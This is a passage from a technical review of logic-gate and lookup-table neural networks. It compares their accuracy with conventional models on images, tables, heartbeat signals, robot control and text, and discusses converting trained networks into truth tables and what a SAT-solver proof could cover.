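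These shortfalls suggest that the 86.29% depends heavily on the teacher, the detectors and careful tuning. The 2024 paper also selected its final CIFAR-10 models on held-out images. Its result is the best so far for networks trained as gates, and anyone who builds the same architecture should expect lower accuracy. Converting a trained conventional network into lookup tables has produced 95.66% on CIFAR-10, so gates can represent more accurate classifiers.

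### Group sum and temperature with up to 2,000 classes

Early work suggested that group sum would become too large for tasks with many classes. Petersen and colleagues used up to 102,400 output bits per class on CIFAR-10. At that rate, 1,000 classes would need more than 100 million output bits.

Brändle and colleagues tested whether so many bits are necessary. They generated artificial data that is easy to classify, so that any failure would point to the output layer. Each example had 784 bits. In each class, between 5 and 40 randomly chosen bits had the same values in every example, and the other bits were random. The number of classes ranged from 2 to 2,000. The gate networks had six layers of 64,000 gates, and a larger version had 256,000 gates in each hidden layer but the same 64,000 output bits. The dense network had three layers of 512 units.

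The dense network stayed above 86% accuracy up to 100 classes and fell to about 50% at 1,000 to 2,000 classes. The large gate network was the most accurate model up to 300 classes and was still more accurate than the dense network at 2,000, where each class has only 32 output bits. Changing the smaller network's output layer to 16,000 or 256,000 bits made no significant difference. Adding gates to the hidden layers improved accuracy, so the features limited accuracy rather than the votes.

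The temperature τ affected accuracy much more than the number of output bits did. Training divides the vote counts by τ before applying softmax. This doesn't change which class has the most votes, so τ affects accuracy only through the gates that training selects.

Suppose two classes have 32,000 output bits each, and the correct one leads by 100 votes. With τ = 1, softmax gives the correct class a probability of practically 100%, so the example no longer contributes to training, even though 100 votes is a tiny lead out of 32,000. With τ = 100, the probability is 73%, and the network continues to learn from the example.

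The reverse happens with 2,000 classes and 32 bits each, where the largest possible lead is 32 votes. With τ = 100, a perfect answer gets a probability of 0.07%, barely above the 0.05% of a random guess. With τ = 1, it gets practically 100%. Small blocks therefore need a lower temperature than large ones.

Real images follow the same pattern. Brändle and colleagues combined several sets of handwritten characters and clothing into a task with up to 67 classes:

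| Model | 2 classes | 11 classes | 67 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 99.58% | 96.20% | 83.53% |
| Gates, τ = 1 | 97.92% | 91.27% | 56.78% |
| Gates, τ = 10 | 98.96% | 96.98% | 83.42% |
| Gates, τ = 100 | 99.27% | 96.87% | 62.12% |

With 67 classes, a poor temperature lowers accuracy by more than 20 points, while with the best one the gate network matches the dense network. Convolutional gate networks reached 88.29% on the same 67 classes with τ = 10, but they were even more sensitive to temperature. With two classes, their accuracy was 31.50% at τ = 1, which is worse than random guessing, and 97.00% at τ = 100.

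The best temperature depends on the number of output bits per class, not on the total. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* recommends a temperature proportional to the square root of that number. This is a natural rule if the bits vary independently, because the random spread of their sum then grows at the same rate. Brändle and colleagues state in their conclusion that the best temperature falls as the number of bits per class rises, but in their results it rises.

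Training at a high temperature could also make a network easier to verify, because a designer could then remove output bits to shrink the vote counters. At τ = 1, many output bits are always 0, always 1, or switch together with others, so accuracy depends on a few of them. At τ = 100, the bits behave more independently, and deleting some at random lowers accuracy only gradually. Brändle and colleagues measured how this pruning affects accuracy, but not how it affects solving time.

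Replacing group sum with other output rules improved accuracy little, if at all. On CIFAR-10, dense layers reduced accuracy from about 51% to between 41% and 44%. Assigning each class a random code and choosing the class whose code matched most closely reached 55.56%, compared with 54.72% for group sum with a better temperature.

### Why gates win on the artificial data

The artificial classes suit gates unusually well. If a class fixes one bit to 1 and another to 0, a single gate can test for that combination. The gate outputs 1 on every example of that class and on about a quarter of the examples from classes that leave both bits random. The group sum adds the outputs of many such gates. The task requires nothing else, and Brändle and colleagues describe the classes as linearly separable.

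A dense network can represent the same solution, but each of its first-layer units receives all 784 bits, at least 744 of which are noise for any given class. With about 600 examples per class, it may fit some of this noise. Its size and learning rate may also have limited its accuracy. The researchers kept its size fixed while they enlarged the gate network, and they list its learning rate as 0.00001, a hundredth of their optimizer's usual default. The experiment is strong evidence that group sum can handle 2,000 classes, but it only weakly supports the claim that gates are better than dense networks at such tasks.

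### ImageNet-32 and the 64-bit explanation

The advantage disappeared on real photographs. Brändle and colleagues trained gate networks with six layers of 256,000 gates on ImageNet-32 and compared them with a dense network that received the same thresholded inputs. At a temperature of τ = 100, the gate networks came close to the dense network's accuracy for up to 100 classes. With more classes, they did not match it at any temperature tried. Doubling every layer to 512,000 gates did not significantly improve accuracy.

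They suggest two reasons. Photographs in the same class vary much more than the artificial examples do, and the reach limit described earlier lets each output bit depend on only 64 of the 9,216 input bits. That is about 0.7% of the input, compared with about 8% on the artificial data.

Their own CIFAR results suggest that the second reason is not the full explanation. The CIFAR networks had the same six layers and the same 9,216 input bits, yet the gate network scored 50.88% on CIFAR-10, while the best dense network scored 49.87%. The two nearly tied on CIFAR-100 (see the table at the start of this section). An and colleagues' networks with private chains of gates also became more accurate, even though each output depended on fewer bits.

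The group sum also partly offsets the limit. With 1,000 classes and 256,000 output bits, each class score sums 256 output bits. If each output bit depends on 64 randomly chosen input bits, the 256 together cover about 83% of the image. Doubling the output bits to 512,000 raises the coverage to 97%, but the larger network was hardly more accurate, so missing parts of the image are unlikely to be the main problem. The network still can't test a combination of more than 64 input bits at once, and recognizing varied objects may require such combinations.

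The amount of data may matter too. A subset of 100 ImageNet classes has roughly 130,000 images, while all 1,000 classes have about 1.3 million. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, too few for either kind of network to learn its classes well. With more images, the dense network can use its 5.8 million real-valued weights, whereas training sets only four bits for each of the 1.5 million gates. Separating this effect from reach would require varying the number of layers while keeping the images and the total number of gates fixed.

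### Conflicting results on CIFAR-100

Published accuracies for convolutional gate networks on CIFAR-100 differ by a factor of two:

| | Brändle and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 30.96% | 58.44% to 62.46% |
| Thresholds per colour value | 3 | 63 |
| Fixed edge detectors | No | Yes |
| Trees in the first layer | 256 | 576 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy in the same study | 65.23% | 68.56% to 70.28% |

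Finer inputs, edge detectors and more trees should all raise accuracy, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. The small difference between the two CIFAR tasks in the later study is harder to explain. Every type of network that Brändle and colleagues tested lost more than half its accuracy between CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The best network of Park and colleagues lost only about eight points out of 70. On the harder task, it had the edge detectors and twice as many thresholds, but Park and colleagues do not measure how much these changes contributed.

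Rüttgers and colleagues reached roughly 28% without convolution, which is closer to the lower figure. Differences in training, including their use of cropped and flipped images, could explain the gap between their result and the 22.54% in the first table.

The 58% to 62% figures are a poor basis for estimating the accuracy cost until another group reproduces them. Comparisons within the study are more reliable because all its networks had the same inputs and overall architecture.

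### Wider networks repeat themselves

Park and colleagues asked why convolutional gate networks stop improving as they get wider. They defined width as the number of trees in the first layer and scaled the later layers in proportion. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over ten training runs levelled off as they added trees.

They suspected that the added trees were repeating the existing ones. To measure this, they compared gates in the same position in two trees and counted the truth-table rows on which the gates differed. For example, XOR and OR differ on one row, while XOR and AND differ on three. A tree of seven gates has 28 rows, so two trees with randomly chosen gates would differ on 14 on average. In the trained networks, the average was 3.05 rows with 128 trees and 1.86 with 512.

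This measure overstates the repetition because it ignores which bits the trees read. Two trees with identical gates can detect different patterns if they read different pixels or maps. Residual initialization may also increase the measured repetition, since trees whose gates mostly still copy an input will look alike. The fact that accuracy levels off is better evidence that the extra trees add little.

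The remedy is to divide the trees into groups and use one group for each image. A small circuit of gates, called a *router*, takes the layer's input and produces a row of bits for each group. The group whose row has the most ones processes the image. During training, the layer blends the groups with softmax weights, and a penalty keeps the router from always choosing the same group.

Most of the increase in variety appeared in the gates that read the input directly. The final version therefore switches only those four gates in each tree and shares the other three among the groups. This removed 21% to 32% of the gate parameters in the affected layer and changed accuracy by at most 0.15 points.

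With the same total number of trees, routing raised accuracy from 68.56% to 70.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.55% to 13.35% on Tiny-ImageNet. A router with random, untrained gates reached 69.35% on CIFAR-10, so nearly half of the gain there came from splitting the trees into groups, and the rest came from learning which group suits which image. Making the routed networks deeper did not raise accuracy further.

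Routing also adds counting inside the network, the kind of computation that makes the output layer hard to verify. The group used depends on the image, so the formula given to the solver must contain every group and a comparison of their votes. The counts are small, at 15 to 31 bits per group, but a tiny change to the input could switch the whole image to a different group, which might make robustness harder to prove. Park and colleagues report the router's effect on accuracy and hardware, but not on verification.

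Coarse inputs cannot explain the 13.35% on Tiny-ImageNet, because that network had 127 thresholds per colour value. These preserve 128 of the 256 original levels and turn each image into about 1.6 million bits. Park and colleagues acknowledge that gate networks still trail convolutional networks and Transformers in accuracy. They name unstable training, wiring that carries information too locally, and a fixed input code as possible causes of the repeated trees.

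## Measured accuracy on tables, sensor signals, control and text

Small safety-critical devices often work with a few measurements or a single sensor signal. Sparse Boolean networks lose much less accuracy on such data than on photographs. On tables of features, they usually come within one or two percentage points of the best conventional models. They match conventional networks in overall accuracy when classifying heartbeats from unseen patients, but miss most beats of the rarer types. They are far behind conventional models on text.

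### Tables of features

Boosted trees are the usual choice for data in tables. They add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) compares XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, with a network whose units are truth tables over at most nine bits. For tasks with two classes, it reports AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

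| Task | Truth tables | XGBoost | Dense network | Linear or logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), AUC | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.883 |
| Compas (reoffending), AUC | 0.742 | 0.736 | 0.732 | 0.721 |
| HELOC (loan repayment), AUC | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.798 |
| Diabetes (return to hospital), accuracy | 58.4% | 59.1% | 60.3% | 58.1% |
| California Housing (prices), error | 0.394 | 0.532 | 0.492 | 0.728 |

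The truth tables trail the best conventional model by at most two points on the four classification tasks. Their large lead on house prices is doubtful, because a single decision tree also beat XGBoost on that task, with an error of 0.514. This suggests that XGBoost was poorly tuned.

These models are not fully Boolean, because their last layer multiplies each truth table's output by a real-valued weight. Benamira and colleagues also trained a smaller version with binary weights, which is closer to what a SAT solver can handle. Its accuracy on Adult was 84.2%, compared with 85.1% for the larger version. It lost 0.6 points on HELOC and 2.3 points on Compas, where it was less accurate than a single decision tree. Its rules on Adult were 34 times shorter in total.

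On Adult, Petersen and colleagues measured a near-tie between their gate network, at 84.8%, and a neural network. They did not include boosted trees, which commonly reach about 87% on this task, so the gate network is probably about two points below the best available model. On the Breast Cancer data, their gate network was the most accurate of four models. But about 70% of the patients had no recurrence, and the decision tree in the comparison reached 71.9%, barely more than a model that always predicts "no recurrence". The dataset also has only 286 patients, so a small lead is weak evidence that gates are better.

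### Why tables suit Boolean networks

Boosted trees, the strongest conventional models for tables, already treat numbers as bits. Each split compares a number with a threshold, such as whether a person is older than 34, and the result is the same as one bit of a thermometer code. Boosted trees therefore face much the same restriction as a gate network. Their remaining advantages are that they choose the thresholds during training and give each result a real-valued weight.

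Tables also tend to have few features, so the limited reach of shallow networks matters less. Benamira and colleagues encoded the 14 features of the Adult dataset in just 100 bits.

On many of these tasks, the highest accuracy any model can reach is also low. Two people with the same age, education and occupation can have different incomes, and a model that sees only those features cannot predict both correctly. Once several models are near that limit, their accuracies differ little, whatever they are built from.

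Sparse Boolean networks do not necessarily lose accuracy on data with many features. On a cancer dataset with 23,689 gene measurements, the truth tables reached 83.48%, more than ten points above the dense network. But a linear model reached 83.33%, so the task needed little more than a weighted sum of individual gene measurements.

### A small rule that training misses

The MONK problems are three artificial tasks from 1991 in which single features are not enough to determine the answer. Each example has six attributes with two to four possible values each, encoded in 17 bits in total. In MONK-2, the answer is "yes" when exactly two attributes have their first value. Always answering "no" is right 67% of the time.

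| Model | MONK-1 | MONK-2 | MONK-3 (with wrong labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 61.4% | 97.0% |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 100% | 70.4% | 100% |
| Neural network | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Logic gates | 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% |

Petersen and colleagues used 72 gates for MONK-2, but a single layer of 30 gates can compute the rule exactly. Its inputs are six bits that indicate whether each attribute has its first value. Each class's score is the number of its gates that output one. The "yes" class has fifteen XOR gates, one for each pair of bits. The "no" class has twelve gates that copy each bit twice and three that always output one. If *k* of the six bits are one, "yes" scores *k*(6 − *k*) and "no" scores 2*k* + 3. When *k* is 2, "yes" wins 8 to 7. For every other *k* it ties or loses, so the circuit is correct if ties go to "no".

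The nine-point loss on MONK-2 is therefore not inherent to using gates. The errors could come from the network's random wiring, from its use of at least four layers, which limited each layer to 18 gates or fewer, or from the training itself. On MONK-3, where some training labels are wrong, the gate network beat the neural network by four points, possibly because it has fewer ways to fit the wrong labels.

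### Heartbeats from unseen patients

A heart monitor is close to the kind of device engineers would want a proof for. In *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the MIT-BIH database, which has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people and about 100,000 beats labelled by cardiologists. They left out four recordings from people with pacemakers, trained on 22 of the others and tested on the remaining 22.

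This split keeps training and test patients apart, except that recordings 201 and 202, one in each set, come from the same man. Separating patients makes the task much harder. When the researchers mixed beats from all patients before splitting them, a four-layer gate network reached 98.35% accuracy. On separate patients, the same design reached 94.28%, an error rate more than three times as high.

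The networks take 138 bits per beat as input, which a separate program computes from the raw signal. These bits describe the time between beats and the shape of the wave. The program takes the position of each beat from the database, so the results leave out any errors that a beat detector would add.

The networks had one to four layers of 8,000 gates, 3,000 four-input tables or 2,000 six-input tables. The most accurate network, at 94.41%, had four layers of two-input tables, which are gates trained with four stored numbers each instead of 16.

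Accuracy is a weak measure here because 43,761 of the 49,400 beats in the test set are normal. A model that labels every beat normal is right 88.6% of the time. The best network makes about half as many errors as that model.

Mommen and colleagues therefore also report the jκ index, which combines two scores:

jκ = *j*/8 + κ/2.

The score *j* adds the recall and precision for the two main types of abnormal beat. Recall is the share of these beats that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Cohen's κ measures how far accuracy exceeds chance agreement, and it is zero for a model that labels every beat normal. The best index, 0.683, came from a different network, which has two layers of gates. Its *j* of about 2.79 and κ of about 0.67 contribute about 0.35 and 0.33 to the index.

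| Model | Accuracy | jκ index |
|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | 88.6% | 0 |
| Earlier gate network, simple thresholds | 91.13% | 0.434 |
| Two-input tables, four layers | 94.41% | 0.669 |
| Gates with rate-coded inputs, two layers | 93.48% | 0.683 |
| Dense network on the same 138 bits | 94.11% | 0.669 |
| Spiking network | 93.70% | Not reported |
| Spiking and convolutional network | 90.00% | 0.631 |
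| Deep convolutional network | 89.00% | 0.701 |
| Ensemble of support vector machines | 94.50% | 0.773 |

Spiking networks communicate through brief pulses and use little power. Support vector machines are an older kind of classifier. The dense network gives the fairest estimate of the accuracy lost by using Boolean units because it reads the same 138 bits. The lookup tables equal or slightly exceed its figures, which are averages over 30 training runs. But the tables' figure is the best of several depths and output temperatures, and the study doesn't describe a separate validation set for choosing between them, so the small lead may come from that choice. Either way, using Boolean units loses almost no accuracy on this task.

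The features matter much more. The earlier gate network, which only applied thresholds to the signal, scored three points lower than the new networks.

### The beats that the networks miss

The two best Boolean networks differ most on the rare beats. Supraventricular beats are early beats that start above the heart's main pumping chambers. Ventricular beats start in those chambers, and a long run of them can be life-threatening. A fusion beat occurs when a normal and a ventricular signal arrive together.

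| Type of beat | Beats in the test set | Recall, two-input tables | Recall, rate-coded gates | Recall, support vector machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 43,761 | 99.7% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Supraventricular | 2,043 | 4.7% | 33.8% | 78.1% |
| Ventricular | 3,208 | 90.1% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Fusion | 388 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 12.4% |

The network with 94.41% accuracy finds only about 96 of the 2,043 supraventricular beats. The support vector machines find more than 16 times as many, but their accuracy is almost the same because they raise more false alarms on normal beats. At about 100,000 heartbeats a day, the two-input tables would raise roughly 300 false alarms daily, the rate-coded gates 2,750 and the support vector machines 4,100. Part of the difference in recall is therefore a choice about which errors to accept, and accuracy counts all errors equally, however harmful they are.

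The jκ index also partly hides the problem, because *j* weights precision and recall equally. A network of four-input tables detected just 0.8% of the supraventricular beats but still scored 0.646 on the index, partly because its precision for that class was 81%.

The missed beats may be due to the features or the training rather than the gates, because the dense network on the same bits had the same jκ index as the two-input tables, 0.669. Mommen and colleagues suggest giving rare beats more weight in training and adding artificial examples of them.

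### What a proof about the heart monitor would cover

The SAT method doesn't directly fit the network with the best jκ index. That network's inputs are *rate-coded*, meaning that each feature becomes a stream of random bits whose share of ones equals the feature's value. The network processes the stream bit by bit. The reported result assumes infinitely long streams, and shorter ones lower the score. A SAT formula describes one pass with fixed inputs, so a proof would also have to account for the randomness.

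The networks with ordinary binary inputs avoid this difficulty, but a proof about them would cover only the 138 input bits, which a feature program computes from the heart signal. On the chip that Mommen and colleagues used, this program occupies 17,064 lookup tables and 53 arithmetic units, while the classifier occupies 3,223 lookup tables. The program writes the times between beats as ordinary 8-bit numbers, so a tiny change in timing can flip all eight bits. To prove that small changes in the heart signal never change the answer, an engineer would have to include the feature program in the formula. Mommen and colleagues did not prove robustness. They call their design verified because they built it and ran it on a chip.

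The study also found that keeping every table entry between 0 and 1 throughout training partly fixed the training failures of deep networks with six-input tables. Without this constraint, a four-layer network had an accuracy of 88.67% and a jκ index of zero, because it classified almost every input as "normal". The constraint raised the accuracy to 94.32% but did not help the rate-coded versions much. Mommen and colleagues call this an early result.

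### Control

A controller, or *policy*, reads a machine's sensors and chooses its next action. Researchers score it by its *return*, the total reward it collects during a run, for example for moving forward without falling. Kresse and Lampert trained their lookup-table controllers on five robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, including Humanoid, which has a two-legged body with 17 motors. They describe the returns as "competitive with standard deep policies", both full-precision networks and those that use few bits per number. The circuits need one or a few clock cycles per action and energy on the order of nanojoules.

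Coarse outputs could reduce such a controller's performance. If the 1,024 tables in the last layer of the standard controller are divided equally among Humanoid's 17 motors, each motor gets about 60 bits, and so about 61 possible commands. The coarseness may matter less than in a classifier, because the controller reads the sensors again after each action and can correct a small error at the next step.

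A high return is also limited evidence of safety, because it is an average over runs and a controller that occasionally falls can still score well. A proof about the circuit alone, which Kresse and Lampert did not attempt, would not rule out a fall either, because the circuit determines only the next command. Proving that the robot stays upright would also require a model of its body and the ground, and that model involves real-number arithmetic that the Boolean circuit avoids.

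### Translation with recurrent gates

Text is harder for gate networks because sentences vary in length and a word's meaning can depend on another word far away. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) adapts the gates to translation, which its authors believe nobody had tried with discrete logic before. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a row of values from each step to the next, much as a chip holds bits in memory between clock cycles. One network reads the source sentence into a state of fixed size, and another produces the translation from that state.

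This encoder–decoder design dates from 2014. A state of fixed size tends to lose the details of long sentences, so language models have since moved to attention, which connects each word directly to any other. Recurrence also lengthens the formula for a SAT solver, because the formula must include a separate copy of the circuit for each step. A 20-word sentence takes at least 20 copies for the reading network alone.

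### A circuit extracted from an attention network

In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced two conventional language models with logic. DistilGPT2 has 82 million parameters and six attention blocks, and BERT-base has 109 million parameters and 12 blocks. Both models classify tweets into four emotion classes, using a dataset of 3,257 training tweets and 1,421 test tweets.

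Attention is difficult to put into tables. For each word, the network computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* from every other word by multiplying the two. Both depend on the input, so neither can be built into a table as a constant. Li and colleagues shorten queries and keys to codes of a few bits. The product of two codes then fits in a table of a few hundred entries, which standard methods for simplifying logic can reduce exactly.

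The circuit also replaces attention's smooth weights with a yes-or-no choice. In the more accurate version, it selects every word whose score is within a small margin of the best. It then counts the selected words of each kind and computes each word's next state using rules made of AND, OR and NOT. Finally, the conditions that hold add integer votes for the four classes.

Li and colleagues replaced one block at a time, starting at the output, and retrained the remaining blocks after each step. They fitted the circuit only on tweets that the original model classified correctly, so it would not copy the model's mistakes. In a single run with DistilGPT2, this raised accuracy from 63.9% to 66.2%.

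| Model | From DistilGPT2 | From BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Circuit that selects words by score | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| Circuit that selects words by learned rules | 57.4% | 63.7% |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 64.0% | 64.0% |

The better circuit loses about eight points of accuracy. The loss looks larger when word counts are the baseline. DistilGPT2 beats word counts by 10.7 points, while its circuit beats them by 2.5, so the circuit keeps less than a quarter of the network's gain. The circuit from BERT keeps a little over 40% of BERT's gain. The version with learned rules, which is closest to pure logic, does no better than word counts.

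Most of the accuracy loss comes from converting the blocks nearest the input. When only the top one to three blocks were converted, accuracy was slightly higher than the original network's, but on 1,421 tweets a difference that small could be due to chance. Accuracy fell with each further block converted.

No one has proved anything about the robustness of these circuits. Li and colleagues checked that the hardware description gives the same answers as their software on every test tweet, which tests the conversion. The logic in the DistilGPT2 circuit has about 240,000 literals (variables or their negations, counting repeats), and a 47-million-bit table translates words into their first codes. A solver would need a copy of the rules for every word in the tweet and a copy of the score tables for every pair of words that attention compares.

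The gap between the circuits and current language models is much wider than eight points. The largest openly released models have around a trillion parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as DistilGPT2. They also write text by repeatedly choosing among tens of thousands of possible next word pieces, while the circuits choose once among four emotions. Li and colleagues leave text generation to future work.

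## Converting trained networks into lookup tables

A designer can train an ordinary neural network and then replace its parts with truth tables, instead of training gates from scratch. This approach has reached 95.66% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.29% for the best network trained as gates. But the converted network is about 400 times larger, and much of it consists of counters, which are the hardest part of a circuit for a SAT solver.

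### A neuron with few inputs is a truth table

The method in *LogicNets* (Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues, 2020) relies on the fact that a neuron with a few inputs of a few bits each can receive only a limited number of input combinations. Running the neuron on every combination and recording the outputs gives a truth table that computes exactly the same function, however complicated the neuron is inside. One neuron in the paper has six one-bit inputs and stores ten 32-bit numbers, or 320 bits, while its truth table takes only 64 bits.

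The table stores whatever the floating-point computation returned, so rounding cannot invalidate a proof about the finished circuit.

The number of rows doubles with each input bit, so a neuron with γ inputs of β bits each needs 2^(βγ) rows. Umuroglu and colleagues estimate that a table with *X* input bits and *Y* output bits takes

(*Y*/3) × (2^(*X*−4) − (−1)^*X*)

of the six-input tables on a reprogrammable chip. With 12 input bits and two output bits, that is 170 tables. With 32 input bits and one output bit, it is about 90 million, far more than any chip had. They therefore allowed at most 15 input bits per neuron.

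Because of this limit, a LogicNets network must be sparse before training starts, much like a gate network. On a particle physics task with 16 measurements and five classes, it reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 75% for a conventional network. On network intrusion detection, it reached 91.3%, compared with 90.1% for a dense binarized network. Using more bits per signal improved accuracy more than adding neurons did, an early sign that passing only one bit between units lowers accuracy.

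NullaNet, an earlier method, handled neurons with many inputs by specifying the output for only a sample of the input combinations. Guo (2025), in *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs*, points out that the resulting circuit may disagree with the original network on unseen inputs.

*ConvLUT* (Andronic, Weng and colleagues, 2026) extends the LogicNets approach to convolution. During training, each table is a small neural network. The method removes the network's weakest connections in stages until only a few inputs remain, then enumerates its truth table. The converted design matched a conventional one at recognizing spoken keywords, with 91.53% accuracy against the conventional design's 91.1%, but was almost five percentage points less accurate at detecting people in images.

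On CIFAR-10, ConvLUT reached 80.08%, about the same as the 2024 gate network with 16 million gates. Most signals between its layers have two bits, so a second bit per signal is not enough to close the gap to conventional networks. Andronic and colleagues call their circuits "verified", but they mean that a simulation of the hardware agreed with the software on test examples.

### Learning only from a teacher's outputs

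*Knowledge distillation* uses a trained network, the teacher, to help train another network, the student. The student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities as well as the correct labels. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* applies it to gate networks with learned wiring, using the training error

α*T*² × (difference from the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × (error on the labels).

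The weight α sets how much the teacher's outputs contribute to the error. The temperature *T* flattens both sets of probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher rates as more likely. The factor *T*² keeps the two parts of the error on a similar scale.

Distillation from a teacher helped little on average. Across 20 tabular datasets, the mean balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, was 76.9% without a teacher and between 76.4% and 77.9% with one, depending on the variant. The largest gain was 15.6 points, on the Liver data, but every variant lowered accuracy on the Stroke data. On Letter, which has 26 classes, the teacher reached 97.0%, the ordinary gate network 72.6% and the best distilled one 75.5%.

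Distillation was more useful for saving time than for improving accuracy. On the Adult data, training with a teacher and without searching for good settings took about three hours and gave 82.60% accuracy. The usual procedure took 13 hours and gave 82.64%.

### How ResoLUT converts a residual network

*ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's inner layers as well as its outputs. The group includes the researchers behind *LILogic Net*. The teacher is a *residual network*, a convolutional network made of two-layer blocks. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its input, so a running total, called the *residual stream*, passes from block to block.

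The teachers are 4 to 12 times wider than the original residual networks. Each output of a layer inside a block depends on only 32 input channels, which makes the layer easier to imitate. Fojcik and colleagues also add random noise while training the teachers, so that they tolerate the errors the tables will introduce.

They then replace every layer that has weights. A converted layer inside a block works in three steps:

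1. *Comparators* compare each incoming number with 15 fixed thresholds and produce a thermometer code. A window of 3 by 3 positions therefore has 135 bits per channel.
2. *Trees* of lookup tables read these bits. Each tree takes 16 bits from a single channel. Four tables read four bits each, and a fifth combines their outputs. All five outputs count as votes.
3. A *counter* adds up the votes. An output channel normally has 256 trees, so the count ranges from 0 to 1,280. A scale and an offset for each channel convert the count into an ordinary value.

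Suppose a channel's average count is 640, with a standard deviation of 40, and its learned scale is 0.5 with no offset. A count of 700 is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the correction is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the stream holds 1.25 at that position, the block raises it to 2.00. A one-bit stream could only keep its value or flip it. The finished network stores these numbers as integers with a fixed number of binary places, so it needs no floating-point arithmetic.

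Fojcik and colleagues derive the wiring from the teacher network. They run 512 training images through it and measure how much each input channel contributes to each output of the original layer. Channels whose contribution varies more get more trees. Within a channel, they draw each tree's 16 bits at random, favouring bits that correlate strongly with the contribution. Each table's four input bits must come from different positions in the window, because two thermometer bits of the same number can never take all four combinations. The wiring then stays fixed, so only the table contents and a few scaling factors need training.

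Conversion proceeds one layer at a time, starting at the input. Converted layers stay fixed, while later ones remain numerical. Each new layer trains on the outputs of the converted layers, so it can correct some of their errors. Its training error combines the error on the labels, the difference from the teacher's class probabilities, and the difference from the output of the numerical layer it replaces. Leaving out the last term lowered the accuracy of an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 from about 92% to 90.68%.

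Each table entry has a score between −1 and 1, and the stored bit is 1 if the score is at least zero. The network computes with these bits even during training, so the tables have no discretization gap. To get a gradient for an input bit, the method compares the table's output when that bit is 0 with its output when the bit is 1. Training with hard bits does not by itself explain ResoLUT's accuracy, since An and colleagues also trained with hard gates and reached only about 50% on CIFAR-10 with random wiring.

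### Accuracy compared with the teachers

The table gives the most accurate version for each task, plus the standard 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. Gate operations are the number of two-input gates per image, counting a separate copy of each lookup table for every position. ImageNet-64 contains the ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Task and network | Teacher | Converted network | Accuracy cost in points | Gate operations per image |
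|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 96.81% | 95.59% | 1.2 | 13.3 billion |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers, twice the trees | 96.81% (standard version) | 95.66% | about 1.2 | 25 billion |
| CIFAR-100, 56 layers | 83.44% | 78.87% | 4.6 | 39.1 billion |
| ImageNet-64, 56 layers | 58.30% | 53.69% | 4.6 | Not in the paper's comparison |

Fojcik and colleagues count 23.24 million different four-input tables in the ImageNet-64 network. The CIFAR-100 network has 18.60 million. ImageNet-64 images also have four times as many positions as CIFAR-100 images, so the ImageNet-64 network probably needs well over 39 billion gates.

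Here too, the measured accuracy loss depends on the baseline. The converted 20-layer network scores more than four points higher than the ordinary ResNet-20, which reaches 91.25%, because its teacher is much wider and learned from an ensemble of four larger networks. Fojcik and colleagues attribute most of their accuracy gains to better teachers. The teacher is also a lenient baseline, since its design makes conversion easier, and the best conventional models exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, usually after training on additional images.

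Conversion loses more accuracy in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, the loss grows from 1.2 points with 20 layers to 2.0 with 56, so the deeper converted network is less accurate even though its teacher is better. On CIFAR-100, the deeper teachers improve enough to outweigh the extra loss, but going from 20 to 56 layers raises the converted network's accuracy by only 0.7 points and requires 86% more tables.

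### What the residual stream contributes

Fojcik and colleagues tested the stream on CIFAR-100 by removing it from the converted network alone or from both networks. The table gives the loss in points relative to the teacher:

| Layers | Stream in both networks | Stream in neither | Stream in the teacher only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | About the same |
| 20 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 32 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 15.8 |

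The loss of 15.8 points overstates the value of the stream, because that teacher had learned to depend on it. When neither network has a stream, the extra loss is 1.8 points with 32 layers and zero with eight. The stream therefore helps mainly by keeping errors from building up over many layers.

The stream also needs few bits. After brief retraining, the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network was as accurate with a stream rounded to three or four bits as with a full-precision one. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points with two bits and by 4.9 points with one. These figures come from a single run of a shallow network, and a one-bit stream may reduce accuracy more in a deep one.

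A stream also makes gate networks trained from scratch much more accurate. On MNIST, an eight-layer version of *LILogic Net* reached only 61.6%. Accuracy rose to 92.5% when gates could also read from two layers back, and to 96.2% when each layer's output was combined with its input by XOR. Both methods carry one bit, and a stream that carries counts instead reached 97.8%.

On CIFAR-10, all three remedies kept the accuracy of six-layer networks at 46% to 50%, while the plain six-layer network did no better than guessing. But a single layer without any stream reached 53.7%, so the remedies did not make depth useful in networks without convolution.

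### Why earlier networks were less accurate

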